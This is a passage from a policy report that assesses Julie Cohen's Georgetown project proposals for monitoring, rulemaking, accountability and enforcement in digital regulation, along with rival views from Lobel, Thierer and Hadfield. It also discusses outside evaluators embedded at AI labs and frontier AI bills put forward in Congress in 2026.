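Other scholars see informal and shared regulation as progress. Lobel (2004), in *The Renew Deal*, combined a large body of legal thought into a single model in which government, industry and civil society share responsibility for public goals. She thinks government doesn't have to choose between central regulation and deregulation. It can set a goal, let companies and local groups look for ways to meet it, and spread the methods that work. A company usually knows its own operations better than any official, and a detailed national rule wastes that knowledge.

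Some of the best evidence for Lobel's model comes from workplace safety, one of the fields she examines. In 1993 the federal safety agency invited the 200 employers in Maine with the most injury claims to run their own safety programmes in return for fewer inspections. Nearly all agreed, and they found far more hazards than inspectors had. The agency tried to extend the scheme nationwide, but a court blocked the plan in 1999 because it had not gone through public comment. Procedural requirements can therefore obstruct collaborative regulation as well as command-and-control regulation. The employers in Maine, however, had a strong reason to cooperate, since the agency knew who they were and could inspect them if they refused. Lobel herself treats unequal power as a problem for her model.

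Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, makes a more pessimistic argument for a similar policy. He argues that technology changes faster than governments can follow, known as the pacing problem, and that governments seldom update the rules they have written. He cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated. He therefore recommends "soft law", such as codes of conduct, technical standards and guidance, as the "second-best option". He accepts that serious risks may need binding rules, especially where harm would be probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he expects courts and recalls to remain available as a fallback.

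Thierer's main example is driverless cars. In 2016 the Department of Transportation considered approving them before sale, but from 2017 it issued voluntary guidance instead. Thierer wrote that only time would show whether this could deliver both safety and innovation. The evidence since then partly supports both sides. The flexible guidance let Waymo and Cruise develop, and Waymo has expanded to several cities and reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. But in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company did not fully disclose this to regulators, who used their binding powers against it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the federal safety agency fined it for breaking a mandatory order to report crashes.

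Cohen answers Lobel mostly by pointing to results. The new methods and intermediaries do not seem to have made oversight of the information economy more effective, she writes, and software creates new ways to cheat. She cites work on diesel emissions tests, which Volkswagen's cars could recognise and pass. She and her colleagues reply to Thierer that the pacing problem comes partly from slow procedure, which legislators can change. Rules that set a target and leave the method to companies can be "extremely effective", they concede, when the firms and products are well defined and the target is easy to specify, which is more true of factory safety than of social networks.

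To settle the matter, someone would have to measure harm without relying on the company or an auditor it pays. Esther Duflo and three other economists did this for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories polluted less. The result supports Cohen's suspicion of intermediaries, but it also supports Lobel's belief that private auditors can do useful public work. Nobody has run a similar experiment on platforms, where researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

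### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The following month OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Cohen's 2025 article predates both arrangements, so the comparison with her account is this report's.

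| | Who grants access | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | The evaluators, though OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Examiners at a large US bank | Federal law | Not the bank | Usually nobody, since the reports are confidential |

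Both arrangements are informal and expert-led in Cohen's sense. They rest on agreements with the companies, and the evaluators' own methods largely determine what counts as a dangerous result. The companies also chose whom to admit, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. Georgetown Law's *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), an earlier paper from Cohen's project, instead calls for access based on statute, modeled partly on the FTC's existing power to order companies to file reports. The EU's AI Act goes some way in this direction by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

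The evaluators are, however, more open than the bank examiners. The public can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic, with some passages missing, but almost never sees a bank examination. Legal access does not guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied her account. Secrecy made the dispute hard for outsiders to judge until journalists published recordings she had made.

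The evaluators could still become dependent in the way Cohen describes. If METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the strongest models, it has a reason to avoid conclusions that might lead Anthropic to withdraw it, even if no one there ever mentions the possibility. A critical report followed by renewed access would be good evidence against this worry. Bank examiners have less to fear from the banks they examine and more power over them. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR can publish its findings but cannot make Anthropic act on them.

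## Proposals for rebuilding regulatory institutions

*Between Truth and Power* goes into far more detail about how regulation went wrong than about how to repair it. The legal scholar Fleur Johns (2021) reviewed the book in *Drowning, Rescuing, and the Law in Between*. In her later work, Cohen assigns the repair to Congress, which would have to rebuild the agencies.

Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* sets out the details in six papers, on monitoring companies, the digital tools that government buys or builds, policymaking, public participation, accountability and enforcement. Cohen wrote the monitoring paper with Brenda Dvoskin, Meg Leta Jones, Paul Ohm and Smitha Krishna Prasad. Nina-Simone Edwards joined Cohen, Jones and Ohm for the papers on policymaking, accountability and enforcement. The project calls these "preliminary concept papers", and most of the proposals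 would need more work to become draft statutes.

### Seeing inside a company

An agency that suspects a social network of showing housing advertisements mostly to white users can learn a good deal from outside by placing test advertisements and recording who sees them. To find out why, it needs access to the training data, the model's settings and the records of earlier tests. For systems where a mistake could be disastrous, such as those that run a power grid, Georgetown Law's monitoring paper suggests that regulators might demand everything needed to reproduce the system's behaviour exactly. The paper acknowledges that this would be expensive and that some of the necessary tools don't exist yet.

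Regulators would also need to know who decides what. The proposal calls for companies to keep an "accountability graph", an organisation chart that also shows how work moves between teams and which team can overrule another.

Companies can cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did. Uber used its data to identify city transport officials and refuse them rides. The proposals would therefore forbid companies to interfere with tests and require them to build in access for regulators. An agency could also order a company to run an experiment, for example to measure whether a particular button misleads people. This would address the common reply that the company doesn't have the information.

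A new Digital Architectures, Systems, and Processes Oversight Board would develop methods and lend experts to existing agencies. It would also gather information on platforms that operate across several industries, and could station supervisors permanently at the most important ones. The proposal doesn't specify how large a platform must be to qualify. A separate board would oversee private auditors, whom agencies would assign at random and pay from fees charged to the companies. The experiment in Gujarat supports that part of the plan.

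A government with access to internal information from every large platform could also use it for surveillance. The proposal would bar police, immigration and national security officials from using the information for unrelated investigations, with limits as strict as those that protect census answers. But a later Congress could remove these limits while keeping the government's access.

### Rules that expect revision

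Better information is of little use to an agency that takes years to write a rule. Cohen and colleagues propose that Congress abolish the special procedure that slowed the FTC's rulemaking, and that agencies revise their rules periodically by default. A rule would stay in force if its agency missed a revision, because letting it expire would reward opponents for stalling. Agencies could also defer some industry objections to a later round of revision, when they had more evidence.

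Several of the tools the authors propose create a governance seam, a deliberate break between parts of a digital system where a regulator can inspect or intervene. They compare it to a border, where officials can check goods entering a country. The European Commission imposed something similar when it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020, requiring Google to store European users' health data separately from the data it uses for advertising for at least ten years.

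Restrictions on data flows could create more of these seams. A regulator might require phones to keep precise location data on the device and release it only to registered apps. It could also regulate the ready-made code that platforms supply to app developers, which often sends data back to the platform. One such rule would reach thousands of apps. The authors prefer these limits to repeated requests for consent. Their new argument is that a small share of users can supply enough data to train a system that then affects everyone, including those who refused consent.

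Some systems would also face continuous adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail, both before launch and as its uses change. Companies would have to notify regulators early enough for government staff and approved outside researchers to run the tests. Passing them would not certify a system as safe.

The proposal would also subject experiments on users to oversight. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 people, few of whom knew, to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would change what they wrote. A company would have to register such an experiment, and a regulator could limit or stop it. The same rules would apply to software that continually adjusts itself to keep people watching, even though this isn't normally called an experiment. Large platforms would have to keep a comparison group for every test.

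Licensing is the strictest tool. Drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors all need approval before use. The authors suggest that large language models could need approval too, with different licences for recommendation systems and advertising auctions. The reactor licence may be the best model for software, because the operator has to log every change to the approved design. This requirement partly answers the objection that drug regulation works only because a pill stays the same after approval.

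### A cap on reposts, from statute to review

In several countries, a "regulatory sandbox" lets companies test new products under lighter rules. Cohen and her co-authors propose the opposite, a policy sandbox, in which an agency tests stricter oversight and adjusts the settings as evidence comes in. They mention a cap on reposts as an example of an adjustable limit and describe the sandbox procedure separately. The following example, with invented figures, shows how the two might work together.

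1. Congress passes a statute that allows the FTC to test limits on how messages spread on large social networks. The statute states the purpose, which is to slow false information about how to vote.
2. The FTC publishes a draft protocol and asks for comments. The protocol explains the policy, the setting that the agency will vary, what it will measure and how often it will reassess.
3. The cap starts at 10,000 reposts per message. After that, the repost button stops working for the message, whatever its content.
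4. The networks report data for six months. False claims about polling places reach 30 percent fewer people, but the cap has also stopped some flood warnings. The agency checks whether people are getting around it by posting screenshots.
5. The FTC raises the cap to 20,000 and measures again. Most of the benefit remains and the flood warnings get through, so it keeps the new figure.
6. The agency's inspector general reviews the records of each decision, and anyone harmed by the cap can challenge it in court.

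With an ordinary rule, the FTC would have to defend the figure of 10,000 before trying any number. Raising it to 20,000 would normally mean repeating the whole procedure, and opponents could sue over each version.

WhatsApp has tried a similar cap voluntarily. In April 2020 it began letting users forward widely shared messages to only one chat at a time, and it soon reported that such forwards had fallen by 70 percent. So a cap can slow messages down, but it is much harder to measure whether it leaves people better informed. An agency would have to show some benefit of that kind to justify the restriction.

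The authors think that limits that apply regardless of content may survive First Amendment challenges more easily than rules against particular kinds of speech. That is probably right, but the government would still have to show that the cap did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The blocked flood warnings would be good evidence that it did.

### Watching the regulators

Agencies with these powers would need closer supervision. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new bodies to supervise them.

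The authors propose a government information commission, an idea they take from the law professor Margaret Kwoka, that would routinely publish what agencies are doing and explain it plainly. People now often have to request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold companies' trade secrets. The authors would narrow that exemption. Congress can do so, but a company could still rely on *Monsanto* to argue that the government must pay for disclosing the company's property.

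An Office of Government Integrity would monitor how agencies use their own computer systems and data. The proposal followed Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gaining access to government systems and the administration dismissing most of the inspectors general who might have investigated. It describes four limits on the office as non-negotiable. Staff could see who had used citizens' personal data but could not open the data. They could read other systems but not change them. They could not copy data out of the systems, and doing so intentionally would be a crime. A log that nobody could alter would record everything the office did, and a committee of Congress would receive regular reports.

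The office could not order another agency to stop, only warn the White House, Congress and, in the worst cases, the public immediately. This fits badly with the paper's own position that disclosure alone may not be enough and that real oversight includes consequences for officials who abuse their power.

The same paper proposes a procedure for agencies to address systemic threats. Congress would name a threat, such as the effect of very large data centres on water supplies, and an agency would choose indicators and monitor them. When an indicator passed a threshold, the agency would identify the companies involved and demand information. It could then require changes in proportion to the possible harm. Companies could challenge the choice of indicators only when they appealed a later action.

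This is more definite than Cohen's earlier definition of systemic threat, which had no threshold. But the agency could also act on emerging concerns that only "a significant minority" of experts share. On a disputed question such as social media and mental health, the result could depend largely on which experts it counted.

### Enforcement

In July 2026 the project turned to what happens after a company breaks the law. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* that settlements too often produce new compliance programmes while leaving the harmful product largely unchanged.

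They would make all but the smallest companies keep "diff maps", named after a program that lists the differences between two files. Suppose an executive tells staff to ask permission before using "precise" location data. Someone has to decide whether "precise" means within 10 metres or 500, and someone else has to write the code. The map would record who made the decision, who wrote the code, and how far the result departed from the instruction.

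Agencies could also order a redesign, a power modeled on the law on defective products. The company would first propose its own repair, and the agency could take the product off the market if it found no plan acceptable. Whenever an agency filed charges, it would have to identify who was responsible, including managers who foresaw the harm and investors who helped design an unlawful business. The proposal is not meant to punish junior developers for innocent mistakes.

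A diff map would be a guide for prosecutors, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to make it as bland as possible. Under the proposal, an incomplete map would itself be a violation. But an agency would already need to know the company well to notice what was missing, so the proposal depends heavily on the monitoring powers.

Georgetown Law scheduled a two-day public symposium for September 2026 to discuss the findings and future directions. The announced speakers included Kwoka and Saule Omarova, who had earlier proposed licences for complex financial products. The announcement, *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026), already described the project in the past tense. The symposium was meant to open the six completed papers to debate rather than add another.

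### Abuse, delay and protected incumbents

An agency that can change its settings quickly can also change them for bad reasons. A president's allies might tighten the cap on reposts shortly before an election. Cohen and colleagues reply that no agency should experiment without authorisation from Congress, or hand that power to private vendors or committees made up largely of industry representatives. They wrote this in April 2025, while Musk's team was reorganising agencies without new legislation. An agency could still misuse an experiment that Congress had approved, so the statute would also need to limit how far and how often the agency could change a setting.

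The authors concede that licensing can be very slow. They would give agencies the money and staff to monitor systems as they run, and they think some delay is worth accepting when public safety is at stake. They do not answer the objection that licences protect established companies. An application that costs $5 million would hardly matter to Google but could put a start-up out of business, and Google might even welcome it. They do propose helping smaller companies comply with other new rules, and Congress could extend that help to licensing or charge fees according to revenue.

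The *Ad Law Reading Room* on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, received the policymaking paper favorably, calling it ambitious and its proposed changes to the APA the most interesting part. Those changes would also be the hardest to get past Congress. Cohen's account of how powerful companies shape the law implies that these companies would fight the plan there, and the papers contain little on how to defeat them.

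### What the courts might allow

Where the proposals conflict with existing law, the authors write, "it is current law that needs to change". Some of the recent rulings leave Congress more room to change it than others do.

*New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020) is the closest precedent for a policy sandbox. The Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to vary the fees that exchanges charge and see how trading changed. A federal appeals court struck the experiment down, mainly because Congress had not authorised the agency to impose expensive requirements just to find out whether there was a problem. Cohen and colleagues describe the ruling as one about costs and benefits, but the court's main reason helps their case, because they propose express authorisation.

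*Ohio v. EPA* is a bigger obstacle to putting off answers to objections. If a court can suspend a rule because the agency failed to answer one concern, an agency that leaves several for the next round takes a serious risk. Congress would have to change the standard courts apply as well as the agency's timetable.

*Loper Bright* may matter less than it first appears, because it concerns the meaning of statutes, while the legitimacy paper mainly proposes that judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of uncertain evidence. The decision also allows Congress to give agencies discretion. A vague statute would still be dangerous, because judges would decide how much discretion it gave.

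*Trump v. Slaughter* does more damage. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had lawfully fired FTC member Rebecca Slaughter without cause. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had protected such officials. The World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026) reported that the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors. The Fed is one of the project's models for an agency that watches indicators and adjusts its settings, but new technology regulators could not count on the same exception.

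The legitimacy paper, published about eight weeks before *Slaughter*, proposed making the Office of Government Integrity an independent agency. After the ruling, a president embarrassed by the office could probably fire its head. The paper also considered placing the office in Congress but suggested that Congress might be too weak a check. That option looks better now, particularly because the office would only inspect and report. Having several enforcers, which the enforcement paper favors, also becomes more valuable because a president cannot fire a state attorney general.

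### Hadfield's private regulators

Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis. She thinks governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the details to industry lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. She proposes a market in regulation, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

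Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would set an outcome, for example that an AI model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the tests and requirements. Every AI developer would have to sign up with one, and the government would check whether the regulators achieved the outcome. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment and talent that public agencies cannot afford.

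Cohen's project also uses private auditors, but it would assign them at random, while Hadfield would let companies choose their regulator. A company might choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that failed the public would lose its licence and all its customers. She thinks capture would be no more likely than with public regulators, and perhaps less likely.

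Hadfield's answer is convincing where the government can observe failure quickly. If a private regulator oversees driverless cars, officials can count the crashes. But with biological weapons, the first clear sign that the tests were too weak might be an attack. Random assignment would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition she relies on.

### The frontier AI bills of December 2026

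By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described them that month in "The strongest AI bills yet". The comparison with Cohen's project is this report's own.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the project's proposals on monitoring. It would require AI companies to host government evaluators, whereas the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which resembles the adjustable settings of a policy sandbox. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long delay by the project's standards.

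Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the licences that Cohen and her co-authors suggest for large language models. The same objections about delay and incumbents apply. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the project's call for agencies to turn broad duties into specific requirements.

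All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, which leaves room for the several enforcers the project wants. But each would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. A president who wanted a particular model released or blocked would have considerable influence over the decision.
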